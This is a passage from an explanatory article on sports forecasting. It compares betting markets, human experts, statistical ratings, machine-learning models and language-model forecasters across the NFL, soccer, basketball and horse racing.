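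The market still appears to make some predictable errors. Baryla, Borghesi and colleagues (2007) found in *Learning, Price Formation and the Early Season Bias in the NBA* that lines on the total points in professional basketball games were biased early in each season. Betting usually moved these lines in the right direction but not far enough, and a simple strategy won 56.7% of its bets against the closing line. Lines on the margin of victory had no similar bias.

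The Glickman and Stern model, which won 65 of 110 NFL bets, is another possible exception. *How often does the best team win?* (2017) explains that the model lets team strengths change over time while pulling them towards the league average, much as Harville's does. But 110 bets is a small sample. A bettor whose true success rate is 55% needs about 1,450 bets, or nearly six seasons of betting on every game, before the expected lead over the break-even rate reaches two standard errors.

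Even a real bias may not last. *Predictability in Major League Sports* reports betting returns grouped by what appears to be the home team's chance of winning. By its NFL figures, backing home underdogs in the second halves of the 2009 to 2025 seasons would have lost about 18%, while backing visiting favourites would have earned about 2%. These were bets on the winner rather than against the spread, and a 2% return on 792 bets could be luck. But there is no sign that visiting favourites were still overpriced, as they had been in Levitt's data.

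## Why do experts gain so little from what they know?

In the NFL, the average expert only matches the statistical systems and is right about four percentage points less often than the betting market, even though experts can look up any published rating and also know who is injured. Researchers have suggested that experts apply their knowledge inconsistently, collect more facts than they can use, overreact to the latest game, or are paid to be interesting rather than accurate. Most experiments on these explanations tested fans or students, so they are only indirect evidence about people who publish forecasts.

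### Inconsistency and the lens model

Psychologists often study inconsistency with the lens model, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. In this model, a forecaster judges the result of a game from cues, such as the teams' records and which team is at home. Montgomery and Lee (2021) use two of the model's terms in *Expert and novice sensitivity to environmental regularities in predicting NFL games*. A cue's validity is how strongly it is related to results, and its utilisation is how strongly it is related to the forecaster's picks. The New York Times editor gave home advantage about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so the editor's utilisation of that cue was too low for its validity.

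A forecaster can also give a cue the right weight on average but vary the weight from game to game. Suppose home advantage is worth 3 points, and a columnist allows 0 points for it in half of his forecasts and 6 in the other half, for no good reason. If the visitors are 2 points better, the home team should win by 1, but he picks the home team only when he allows 6. If the visitors are 4 points better, the visitors should win by 1, but he picks them only when he allows 0. Whenever the visitors are up to 6 points better, his picks are no more accurate than coin tosses.

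This inconsistency does limited damage because the affected games are all close. If NFL results vary around the best forecast with a standard deviation of 13 points, a team that should win by 1 point wins about 53% of the time, so tossing a coin gives only three fewer correct picks in 100 such games. If team strengths have a standard deviation of 6 points, as assumed earlier for shrinkage, about a quarter of games are affected. The columnist then gets about three fewer picks right in a 256-game season because of his inconsistency.

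In its simplest form, the lens model breaks accuracy down into three parts:

accuracy = predictability × matching × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the forecasts and the results. Predictability is the accuracy that the best possible weighting of the cues would achieve. Matching is the correlation between the forecaster's usual rule and that best weighting, and consistency is the correlation between the actual forecasts and the usual rule. The full equation adds a term for anything useful the forecaster knows beyond the cues.

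In the NFL, predictability is about 0.5 if margins have a standard deviation of 15 points and the best forecasts typically miss by 13 points. A forecaster whose usual rule is perfect but whose consistency is 0.8 has an accuracy of 0.5 × 1 × 0.8, or 0.4, where accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual margins. Ignoring home advantage, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to picking about 67% of winners, and a correlation of 0.4 to about 63%. This difference of about four percentage points is as large as the gap between the betting market and the average expert, so inconsistency could explain the whole gap if experts were this inconsistent.

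Inconsistency may explain only a small part of why experts gain so little from what they know. Replacing the New York Times editor with a bootstrapping model, which removes inconsistency, improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the average gain that Kaufmann and Wittmann found for experts would amount to about the same in NFL picks. However, a bootstrapping model also leaves out whatever the expert knew beyond the model's cues, so inconsistency could reduce accuracy by more than the net gain suggests.

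Majority votes were more accurate than the average individual among both experts and novices. The 71 media experts whom Montgomery and Lee studied were right about 160 times out of 256 on average in 2017, and their majority was right 172 times. The study's novices were 1,700 people whom Lee and colleagues had recruited online to predict the same games. The study formed composite novices by taking each week's picks from one randomly chosen person. These composites averaged about 146 correct picks, and the novices' majority got 158.

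Voting added 12 correct picks in both groups, or nearly 5 percentage points. Inconsistency probably explains only some of that gain, because voting also reduces the effect of lasting differences of opinion and picks of upsets.

### Can a forecaster have too much information?

Extra information could make forecasts worse if it distracts people from more useful facts. It could also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information.

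The psychologist Art Markman describes one of these studies in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). People who knew college football well predicted games without being told which teams were playing. They first saw six statistics for each team, such as its average yards gained, then predicted the winner and the margin and stated their confidence. They forecast the same game again after each six additional statistics, until they had seen 30.

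| Statistics seen for each team | Winners picked | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 68% |
| 30 | 67% | 79% |

A gain of 4 percentage points is large for football forecasting and about the same as the market's lead over the average NFL expert, though Markman treats the accuracy as essentially unchanged. If the gain was more than luck, the extra statistics were useful.

If the forecasters had been scored on their probabilities, their overconfidence would have cancelled the benefit of the extra statistics. If they gave every pick their average confidence, their expected Brier score would be 0.236 with six statistics (0.63 × 0.37 + (0.68 − 0.63)²) and the same with 30 (0.67 × 0.33 + (0.79 − 0.67)²). However, overconfidence does not change which team a person picks, so it cannot explain a low success rate.

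*The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) found that an extra fact can lead people to pick the wrong team. In four experiments, participants predicted the results of professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half of them also saw the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident but made participants less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics and tended to bet on familiar teams. When fans bet real money, those who saw the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

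The experiments were designed so that team names could add little. A half-time score is much better evidence than anything available beforehand, and the win record already contains most of what a name would suggest about a team's strength. A columnist writing before the game has no half-time score to neglect, so the same mistake would probably harm his forecasts less.

Familiarity can help even someone who knows nothing else. In *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds (2011) asked Turkish and English students to forecast English soccer matches. The Turkish students knew very little about English soccer and chose teams whose names or cities they recognised, yet they did almost as well as the English students. Recognition is a useful cue because a foreigner is more likely to have heard of a successful club or one from a big city. It does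 harm when people rely on it instead of a better cue, as in the basketball experiments.

Thinking about the reasons for a pick might also bring less useful facts to mind. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* describes a 1999 study by Halberstadt and Levine in which people who considered themselves basketball experts predicted the eight round-of-16 games of the 1995 or 1996 national college tournament. Those told to list three reasons for each pick were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 70.4% for those told to follow their intuition. Teams favoured by the betting spread won 78.1% of the time.

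The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the two tournaments supplied only 16 games, so the gap of 5.2 percentage points amounts to less than one game. Testing more people on the same games gives stronger evidence that the groups picked differently, but it does not show that intuition would do better on other games. A single upset could have put the people who gave reasons ahead if they had been more likely to pick it.

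*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made predictions about 724 professional games in several sports. Some only picked the winner, while others first predicted a detail, such as the score or the number of hits each baseball team would get. Those who predicted details made worse picks because they gave less weight to useful information. Kelly ruled out inattention, fatigue and thinking too hard as explanations, and suggests that predicting details brings to mind facts that are little help in predicting who will win.

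The effect was real but small. To reduce the influence of luck, the researchers measured how often people made a "wise" pick by choosing the team with the better chance, whether or not it won. In a talk on the research, Kelly (2014) put the average difference at 2.9 percentage points. If the better team wins 60% of the time, each unwise pick lowers the chance of being right by 20 points, so people who predicted scores would get only about 0.6 fewer winners right in every 100 games. Soccer pundits such as Lawrenson and Merson have to predict scores for their broadcasters, but an effect this small would hardly change their records.

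*Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* also reports a study in which the psychologist Tina Kiesler and her colleagues gave people a 25-question test on basketball and asked them to pick tournament winners. Accuracy rose with knowledge up to a point and then fell, and the people who knew the most picked worst. Their stated reasons suggested that they relied on specific facts and neglected the teams' past performance. This pattern cannot be a general rule for sport, since the 71 NFL experts picked about 14 more winners than the composite novices did.

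Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that as new information arrived, forecasters' accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate. The forecasters were following events that developed over time, so new information could resolve much of the uncertainty, whereas additional statistics about past football games mostly overlap with the earlier ones.

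### Do forecasters overreact to the last game?

The latest game is the easiest to remember, but it usually adds little information to the earlier games. Suppose an NFL team has played eight games and then does 20 points better than expected in its ninth. Under the assumptions used earlier for shrinkage, its rating should rise by only about 1.5 points, so a forecaster who raises it by 5 has overreacted.

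Richard Vergin studied 15 seasons of NFL betting to see whether bettors overreact to recent results. Stekler and colleagues report that, in most of the cases he examined, bettors overrated teams that had just done very well and gave too little weight to older results. A 1997 study by Gray and Gray also found that the NFL betting market overreacted to recent information.

Researchers disagree about a similar belief in basketball, that a team on a winning streak has a "hot hand" and is more likely to win again. In 1989 Colin Camerer argued that the hot hand was a myth and that bettors misunderstood random sequences. In 1993 Brown and Sauer concluded that the belief affected the point spread, but they could not tell whether the hot hand was real.

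Vergin studied the betting market, which forecasts better than experts do, so his result is weak evidence about experts even if he was right. Overreaction can explain why experts do worse than the market only if they overreact more than bettors. His result may also be partly due to luck, since the 2022 review of 628 simple betting rules found none that was significantly profitable by its strict standard.

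Evidence about experts themselves is mixed. Stone found that college football voters moved a top-ten team down about twice as far as they should have after a loss. But Montgomery and Lee found no sign that NFL experts favoured a team because of an unexpected win the week before, or picked against one because of an unexpected loss. The experts were right to ignore surprise wins, at least in 2017, when teams coming off a surprise win won 32 of 64 games against teams that were not. However, Montgomery and Lee did not consider winning margins, so they could have missed the kind of overreaction to big wins that Vergin described.

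Singleton, Reade and Brown (2019), in *Going with your Gut*, asked whether forecasters improve their predictions when they change their minds. They studied 150 people who predicted the score of all 380 Premier League matches in the 2017–18 season on the website Superbru. Participants could change a forecast at any time before kick-off, and did so for about 6% of the 57,000 forecasts.

| Forecasts | Correct scores |
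|---|---|
| Never changed | 9.3% |
| Changed, first version | 9.2% |
| Changed, final version | 7.7% |

The players would have got more scores right if they had kept their first forecasts. The difference remained after the economists allowed for each player's ability and for how predictable the match was. Revisions that raised the number of goals tended to make a forecast worse, while those that lowered it usually helped.

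Changing a forecast did not make the players worse at predicting the result. In the roughly 1,700 cases where players switched their predicted result, the new pick was right 36.6% of the time and the original would have been right 35.2% of the time, a difference that could easily be luck. Both rates are far below the players' overall accuracy of 50%, probably because people change their minds most often about matches that are hard to call.

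Part of the reason may be that players changed some draws into wins. In the earlier Poisson example, changing a forecast from 1–1 to 2–1 lowers the chance of getting the exact score right from 12.3% to 9.2% but raises the chance of getting the result right from 26% to 46%. A player who did this would get fewer exact scores right without having judged the match badly.

Players typically made their final forecast about a minute after their first, so most of the changes were not a reaction to news, although a few players waited days or weeks. They may have looked up the betting odds in that minute, or just had second thoughts. The total loss was small, at about 54 correct scores among all 150 players over the season, or roughly one for every three players.

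### Are experts paid to be right?

Newspapers and broadcasters want an audience, and predicting an upset may attract more attention than picking the favourite. An expert might therefore predict an upset without believing it is the most likely result. His predictions will be right less often, but readers may remember an upset he predicted correctly.

Knowingly picking underdogs could make an expert much less accurate. Suppose a columnist picks one underdog a week that he knows has a 35% chance of winning, against 65% for the favourite. Each such choice lowers his expected number of correct picks by 0.3. Over the 17 weeks of the 2017 season, he would expect about 5 fewer correct picks, which would lower his accuracy by 2 percentage points, half the gap between the average expert and the betting market.

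But the evidence that experts do this is slight. Montgomery and Lee found that experts who followed the majority less closely tended to give less weight to the teams' records. They suggest that some were making "dark horse" picks to raise their profile, but call this speculative. Experts who distrust records because they think they know better would produce the same pattern. All 71 experts leaned towards the majority's choice overall, so none was a consistent contrarian.

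The opposite temptation is herding, or copying other experts' picks, because an expert who is wrong along with everyone else is unlikely to be blamed. Copying the majority should improve an expert's success rate, since the majority is usually more accurate than its members, so herding cannot explain a low one. But it would make the majority itself less accurate by leaving fewer independent opinions to combine. *Applying Cognitive Models to Evaluate Bias in Expert Predictions for NFL Games*, a conference talk, proposed measuring herding in experts' picks from 2014 to 2019. Agreement alone does not prove herding, since experts who have never read one another will still pick the same strong teams.

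English soccer's bookmakers, who lose money when they are wrong, forecast much more accurately than its newspaper tipsters, which is some indirect evidence that incentives matter. Stekler and colleagues argue that experts with a financial stake are likely to know more. If so, money may attract better forecasters or pay for better data without necessarily making the same person forecast better.

Experiments with fans suggest that paying for accuracy does not remove every bias. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) asked NFL fans to predict the winner of one game and promised them either $5 or $50 if they were right. Even when offered $50, fans of one of the teams were much more likely than neutral fans to pick that team. In a related study, Massey and colleagues (2011) asked fans for predictions every week of the 2008 season. The fans remained too optimistic about their favourite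 teams throughout, despite rewards for accuracy and regular feedback.

These fans apparently believed their forecasts, whereas an expert who picks an upset for attention does not. A better test would be to pay experts for accurate private forecasts and compare these with their published picks. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much of the experts' error comes from a wish to entertain.

### Experts who use simple facts well

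Montgomery and Lee's main result is that, in one important respect, the NFL experts of 2017 used information almost as well as they could have, whereas the explanations so far assume that experts use it badly. The experts gave close to the best possible weight to home advantage, win–loss records and the majority opinion in the media. The novices gave all three too little weight and almost ignored home advantage.

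Counting how often each expert picked the home team would not have shown this. Nearly everyone picks the home team when it is the obvious favourite, so that pick is no evidence of whether a forecaster favours home teams. Picking the home team in an even game is much better evidence that they do.

Montgomery and Lee separated the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. It gives every game a number, d, for how easy it was to predict, and every forecaster a number, c, for how far he leans towards home teams. A negative c means that he favours them. The chance that he picks the home team is the share of a standard bell curve below

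d/2 − c if the home team won, or −d/2 − c if the visitors won

When the Buffalo Bills hosted the New York Jets, 69 of the 71 experts correctly picked the Bills, so d is large. When Washington hosted the Philadelphia Eagles, only 43 correctly picked the Eagles, so d is small. If nearly everyone picks the loser, d is negative.

A lean has more effect in harder games. When the home team wins an easy game with d = 3, a neutral forecaster (c = 0) picks the home team 93% of the time, and one with c = −0.3 picks it 96%. When the visitors win a difficult game with d = 0.4, the neutral forecaster picks the home team 42% of the time and the other forecaster picks it 54%. The method estimates each person's lean by finding the value of c that best fits all of their picks.

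Montgomery and Lee then calculated how many winners forecasters would pick if they leaned more or less on each cue. Some lean towards home teams helps because they win more often, but too much makes a forecaster pick home teams that are clearly weaker. The typical expert was close to the best value for all three cues. Novices leaned less on win–loss records and majority opinion, and each of these weaker leans was equivalent to more than 10 fewer correct picks over the season.

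The experts also did better than the simplest rules. The average expert picked about 160 winners in the 256 games of 2017. Always picking the home team would have got 140. Picking the team with the better record would have got 116 of the 187 games in which the records differed, and tossing a coin for the other 69 would bring that rule's expected total to 150.5.

These results seem to conflict with those for the New York Times editor, who gave home advantage far too little weight. He may have been worse than most experts, but home advantage was also larger in his time. Home teams won 61% of the games in the study of his forecasts and only 55% in 2017, so a slight lean towards home teams would have been far too small in the 1990s but nearly right in 2017.

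Montgomery and Lee's "near-optimal" finding is limited because they tested each cue separately, and an expert can give each one about the right weight but still combine them badly. Home advantage and win–loss records favoured the same team in only 95 of the 187 games where the records differed, so experts often had to choose between them. Experts who leaned more towards home teams tended to lean less towards the better record, which suggests that they settled this conflict differently. The result for majority opinion is also partly circular, because the experts' own picks helped form the majority. The study covers only one season.

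The experts clearly knew which simple facts mattered. If they fall short of the market, the reason is more likely to be how they combine those facts, or what they add to them, than ignorance of home advantage or the standings.

### How much room does chance leave?

Even an expert with excellent judgement cannot predict a fumble in the last minute. Stekler and colleagues note that the point spread is unbiased but usually explains little of the variation in football margins. All good forecasters therefore have success rates in a narrow range.

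The table shows roughly how many winners a forecaster would pick at different levels of accuracy. It assumes that the predicted and actual margins follow bell curves, and it leaves out home advantage.

| Correlation between predicted and actual margins | Winners picked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

If 0.5 is about the highest correlation anyone can reach in the NFL, the best forecaster is only 17 percentage points ahead of someone who knows nothing. A forecaster who reaches four-fifths of that correlation is less than 4 points behind the best. One forecaster can therefore know considerably more than another and still have a similar record.

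Inside knowledge also makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose an expert has the same information as a good model in nine games out of ten, and in the tenth he also knows something worth 5 points to one of the teams, such as an unreported injury. This extra knowledge changes his pick in only about a quarter of the games where he has it. In the rest, it either favors the team he would have picked anyway or is too small to outweigh the difference between the teams.

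Over a 256-game season, the expert would disagree with the model about six times and finish an average of one game ahead. Luck would typically move the gap between them by two or three games a season. His expected lead would take about 25 seasons to reach two standard errors, even though he had valuable information about more than 20 games every year. A tie between experts and a model therefore does not show that the experts have no extra information.

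The same limit applies to models. A new rating that correctly adjusted for injuries in one game out of ten would also gain about one game over an older rating, and luck would hide most of that improvement.

However, chance cannot explain a record clearly worse than a naive forecast, such as that of the German newspaper tipsters. The way they made their picks must have lowered their accuracy by more than their knowledge raised it.

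## Does adding human judgement or newer AI to a model improve its forecasts?

If an expert is only as accurate as a model but has information the model lacks, combining their forecasts can be more accurate than using either alone. The gain is larger when their errors overlap less.

### How much can averaging two forecasts gain?

Suppose a model and an expert both forecast NFL margins, and each typically misjudges the true difference between two teams by 4 points. If their errors have a correlation of r, the average of the two forecasts typically misjudges it by

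4 × √((1 + r)/2)

If the two forecasters' errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the average is off by 2.8 points, because one's overestimate often offsets the other's underestimate. If both rely on the same scores and make nearly the same mistakes, r might be 0.9, and the average is still off by 3.9 points. The table converts these figures into winners picked, using the same assumptions about NFL margins as the previous section.

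| Forecast | Typical misjudgement | Winners picked |
|---|---|---|
| Model or expert alone | 4.0 points | 64.5% |
| Average, errors correlated 0.9 | 3.9 points | 64.6% |
| Average, errors correlated 0.5 | 3.5 points | 65.0% |
| Average, unrelated errors | 2.8 points | 65.5% |

Even with unrelated errors, averaging gains only two or three games in a 256-game season.

Averaging a model's forecast with a weaker expert's can also make it less accurate. If the expert is typically off by 6 points and the model by 4, the average has a squared error of 13 + 12r, where r is the correlation between their errors. The model's own squared error is 16, so a simple average beats the model only if r is below 0.25. Giving the better forecast more weight reduces this risk, as Fair and Oster's regression did for college rankings.

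### Combining a horse-racing model with the public odds

The best-known successful combination comes from a professional gambler. Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a chapter that first appeared in 1994, describes the system he used to bet on races in Hong Kong. A statistical model estimated each horse's chance of winning, and a second step combined this estimate with the chance implied by the public's betting. A combination of this kind can take the form

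combined chance = (model's chance)^a × (public's chance)^b, rescaled so that the field adds up to 100%

Results of past races determine a and b. If a is close to zero, the model adds nothing to the odds.

Suppose the model gives a horse a 20% chance and the odds imply 10%. If a and b are both 0.5, and the two sources agree on the relative chances of the other horses, the combined chance is 14.3%. A $1 bet that pays back $8 if it wins, including the stake, would return an average of $1.60 if the model is right and $1.14 if the combined figure is right, so it looks profitable on either estimate.

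The difference matters when deciding how much to stake. The Kelly criterion is a formula for the share of a bettor's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run:

share = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on a winning $1 bet, in this case $7. The formula recommends staking 8.6% of the bettor's money at the model's 20%, but only 2.0% at the combined 14.3%. If the combined figure is right, someone who trusts the model alone will stake about four times the recommended amount, and a long series of such bets will shrink the bettor's money even though each has a positive expected profit. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Benter staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount as a further protection against errors in his estimates.

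Benter reports significant success from betting. This is a gambler's account of his own results, but it covers five years of real bets. It is harder to tell how much human judgement contributed, because the public odds may also reflect models.

### Adding journalists' previews to a soccer model

*Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (Beal, Middleton and colleagues, 2020) used a more clearly human source, The Guardian's previews of Premier League matches. A program assigned each sentence of a preview to one of the two teams and counted its words. A random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned which words tended to go with which results.

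A second random forest combined the text forecast with bookmakers' odds and the Dixon–Coles model, a 1997 refinement of the Poisson goal model. The researchers tested the forecasts on 300 matches in each of the three seasons from 2016–17 to 2018–19, using only earlier seasons for training.

| Forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Bookmakers' favourite | 52.4% |
| Previews alone | 53.5% |
| Dixon–Coles model | 59.1% |
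| Model and odds, without previews | 56% or 59% |
| Model, odds and previews | 63.2% |

The fourth row has two figures because Beal and colleagues report only that accuracy was 7% lower without the text. Accuracy without the text was 56% if they meant percentage points and 59% if they meant a relative fall. The previews added between 4 and 7 percentage points, or roughly 40 to 63 correct picks in 900 matches, which is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

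But the benchmarks look odd. The Dixon–Coles model beats the bookmakers by almost 7 percentage points, whereas Forrest and colleagues found that a detailed model and the bookmakers were about equal. Beal and colleagues also quote 59.1% as the Dixon–Coles model's average accuracy in earlier research, so that figure may not come from these 900 matches. In two of the same three seasons, the best pundit and the best version of Reade and colleagues' model were each right about 55% of the time. An accuracy of 63% would be a large improvement on that, and the result needs to be repeated on new seasons.

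Even if the gain is real, it may come from facts in the previews rather than the journalists' judgement. One preview, for example, mentions that Tottenham will be without the defender Kieran Trippier, which anyone could add to a model. To tell which is responsible, researchers would have to compare the full previews with a bare list of injuries and suspensions.

An expert can also contribute by designing the model. *The Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Results in Team Sport* (Bunker and Susnjak, 2019) describes a 2006 study of 76 Tottenham matches. A model built from four variables using expert knowledge was right 59.2% of the time, beating methods that learned their own rules from the data. With so few matches, the success rate has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

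### Following a model on every pick

Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a post on a blog run by three behavioural scientists, describes how one of them won a contest using a statistical model for every pick. The contest, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, required 239 picks against the NFL point spread over 16 weeks. He followed the Massey-Peabody ratings, a model by the Wharton professor Cade Massey and the sports analyst Rufus Peabody, and refused to overrule them when a pick felt wrong.

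His colleagues all picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. The post's explanation is that people first decide who will win, ignoring the spread, and then stick with that team. This bias probably isn't why they lost the contest. Favourites beat the spread about half the time, so picking too many of them is on average no worse than tossing a coin.

The win must therefore have come from the model's own advantage, from luck, or from both. A model that was right 53% of the time against the spread would average about 127 correct picks out of 239, compared with 119.5 for a coin, but luck typically moves a total by nearly 8. The luckiest of five rivals who tossed coins would average about 128. A win in one season is therefore weak evidence that the model was better. According to the post, the model beats the Las Vegas line only for some games, whereas the contest required a pick for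 nearly all of them.

The contest also didn't test overruling a model, because the colleagues were not using one. To test that, researchers would need a model's original picks and the same person's revised ones. The damage from a few bad revisions would be hard to detect. If the model is right 53% of the time, a user who reverses 40 picks at random loses an average of 2.4 correct picks over the season.

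### Has machine learning overtaken simple ratings?

Machine-learning methods find patterns in data with less guidance from the researcher than an ordinary regression needs. Bunker and Susnjak reviewed 31 studies that applied them to team sports between 1996 and 2019. Several studies reported that their models beat human experts, usually in tests on very few games. In a 2009 study of professional basketball, a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of adjustable weights, picked 74.3% of winners, compared with 68.7% for experts from USA Today. The test had only 30 games, so the network's result has a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is larger than its 5.6-point lead.

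At the 2003 Rugby World Cup, several computer models correctly predicted between 39 and 44.5 of the 48 matches. The 42 experts averaged 40.7, but the best of them got 46. In a larger study of four sports from 2002 to 2007, a neural network predicted 67.5% of results correctly, compared with 60% to 65% for experts.

Some of the highest accuracy figures in the review are hard to believe. One 2019 study reports 91.8% accuracy for professional ice hockey, where betting favourites have won only about 60% of games in recent seasons. The most likely explanation is that the method used information from the games it was meant to predict, as the football regressions of the 1980s did.

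*Forecasting college football game outcomes using modern modeling techniques* is a better test because it compares complex and simple methods on the same new games. The methods were trained on the 2011 to 2014 seasons, with up to 83 statistics about each game's teams, and tested on the 2015 season. The lasso in the table is a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets many to zero. Gradient boosting builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

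| Method | Winners picked | Typical miss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 75.0% | 17.0 |
| Random forest | 72.9% | 17.0 |
| Bayesian linear model | 72.2% | 17.0 |
| Gradient boosting | 71.7% | 17.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.7% | 17.7 |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 17.4 |

The two linear methods did as well as the best complex ones. The extra statistics don't seem to have helped much either. Harville's model, which uses only past scores, picked 73% of winners in 2017 with a typical error of 15.9 points, though that was a different season and may have been easier to predict.

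A complex method may also succeed because of a simple rating it includes. Before the 2018 soccer World Cup, a team led by the statistician Andreas Groll gave a random forest 20 characteristics of each national side, including bookmakers' odds, the players' average age and the country's economic output. Grennell (2018) reports in *To beat Vegas bookies at the World Cup* that the most important input was an ability score calculated from the past eight years' results. The model correctly forecast 15 of the first 24 matches. It rated Spain the most likely champion, narrowly ahead of Germany, but Germany went out in the group stage and France won.

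### Language models at the 2026 World Cup

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read team news and previews directly. Testing them on past games can be misleading because the results may be in their training data. Several research groups avoided this problem at the 2026 World Cup by using models released before the tournament and collecting forecasts before each of the 104 matches kicked off.

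*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a file on both teams and let them search the web. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) asked four models for probabilities and virtual bets. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with and without web search. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 systems with betting prices and a group of fans.

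The Brier scores in the table add up the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss. A forecast that gave each result a one-in-three chance would score 0.667.

| Study | AI forecasts | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | 63.9% right on average | Bookmaker's favourite, 64.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Brier scores of 0.471 to 0.483 | Betting odds, 0.469 |
| Schröder and colleagues | Best model's Brier score, 0.497 | Closing odds, 0.498 |
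| Wang, Gui and colleagues | 58.6% to 70.7% right | BetVictor 68.3%, Polymarket 65.4%, fans 69.7% |

The best language models were about as accurate as the betting market. The 70.7% in the last row is the result for the best of 13 systems, and its lead over the bookmaker BetVictor amounts to two or three matches. The study's forecasts and benchmarks also didn't have exactly the same timing or cover exactly the same matches.

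Scores from different studies are not comparable. The market's Brier score for the same 104 matches is 0.469 in one study and 0.498 in another, so the researchers must have used different odds or recorded some results differently.

A small advantage over the market would not have shown up in one tournament. The six models that Wang, Bian and colleagues tested each picked the bookmaker's favourite in at least 85% of matches, so each made a different pick in at most 15 matches. Luck alone could change the gap in correct picks between a model and the bookmaker's favourites by up to four matches.

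Web search probably explains part of the similarity. Schröder and colleagues found that search improved the models' Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512, and that models with search were far more likely to mention betting odds in their explanations. In Ding and colleagues' study, each model's probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the market's, so these forecasts may partly copy the market. Wang, Gui and colleagues found no reliable gain from search, but their models without search still received news, statistics and available odds.

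Combining the models gained little because their forecasts were similar. Across the seven models in Schröder and colleagues' study, the probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the typical model. This gain implies that the models usually differed from their average by about 4 percentage points on each result. They also shared large mistakes. Before the tournament, every model predicted under all conditions that Portugal would win Group K, but Colombia won it.

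Ding and colleagues' betting test is another case of overriding a good forecast. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast, yet 58% of its bets went against the market's favourite, and those bets lost 24% of the money staked. Two other models also lost on such bets, while Grok made a profit on only five. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned about 10%. But Claude's loss could be due to luck, because it made only about 42 bets against the favourite, and at odds of around 4.0 luck would typically move the return on that many bets by more than 25 percentage points.

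Forecasting the whole tournament in advance was harder. Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, asked ten AI assistants for a complete forecast before the first match. The assistants each got between 42 and 46 of the 72 group matches right, and only one named Spain as champion. The bookmaker's favourites in Wang, Bian and colleagues' study were right on 46 group matches, but the bookmaker had later information.

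None of these studies compared language models with published pundits, and hardly anyone compared them with a simple rating. One exception is a hobbyist's comparison, omgmog's *How the five AIs actually did* (2026), which used a scoring rule that rewarded exact scores. A fixed lookup table called Ranking Bot earned 59 points in the group stage, and five language models earned between 52 and 67.

### Can a language model build a winning betting model?

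Grady and colleagues had five language models write their own statistical models and use them to bet through a simulated 2023–24 Premier League season, rather than forecast matches directly. The language models received decades of results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and new data after each day's matches. Each made five attempts.

All five AI models lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Only 3 of the 25 attempts made a profit, and 6 ended in bankruptcy. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% made the task harder, but on the bets the models placed, their forecasts were also less accurate than the bookmakers' odds.

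The season was already over, so this was not a clean test of forecasting. GPT-5.4's output mentioned remembering Manchester City's 3–0 win at Burnley. The researchers had told the models to follow a fixed set of rules and found no sign that the models used such memories. Any memory of the results should have helped the models, so it cannot explain their losses.

Many of the failures were practical. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly formula but never managed to use it, and in one attempt it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In 22 of the 25 attempts, the models had no general method for newly promoted teams, although Luton had not played in the top division since 1992. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 used the bookmakers' odds in place of the missing history. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 found that its own model had no advantage over the closing line and switched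 to a blend of a Poisson goal model and the market's probabilities, much as Benter had done for horses.
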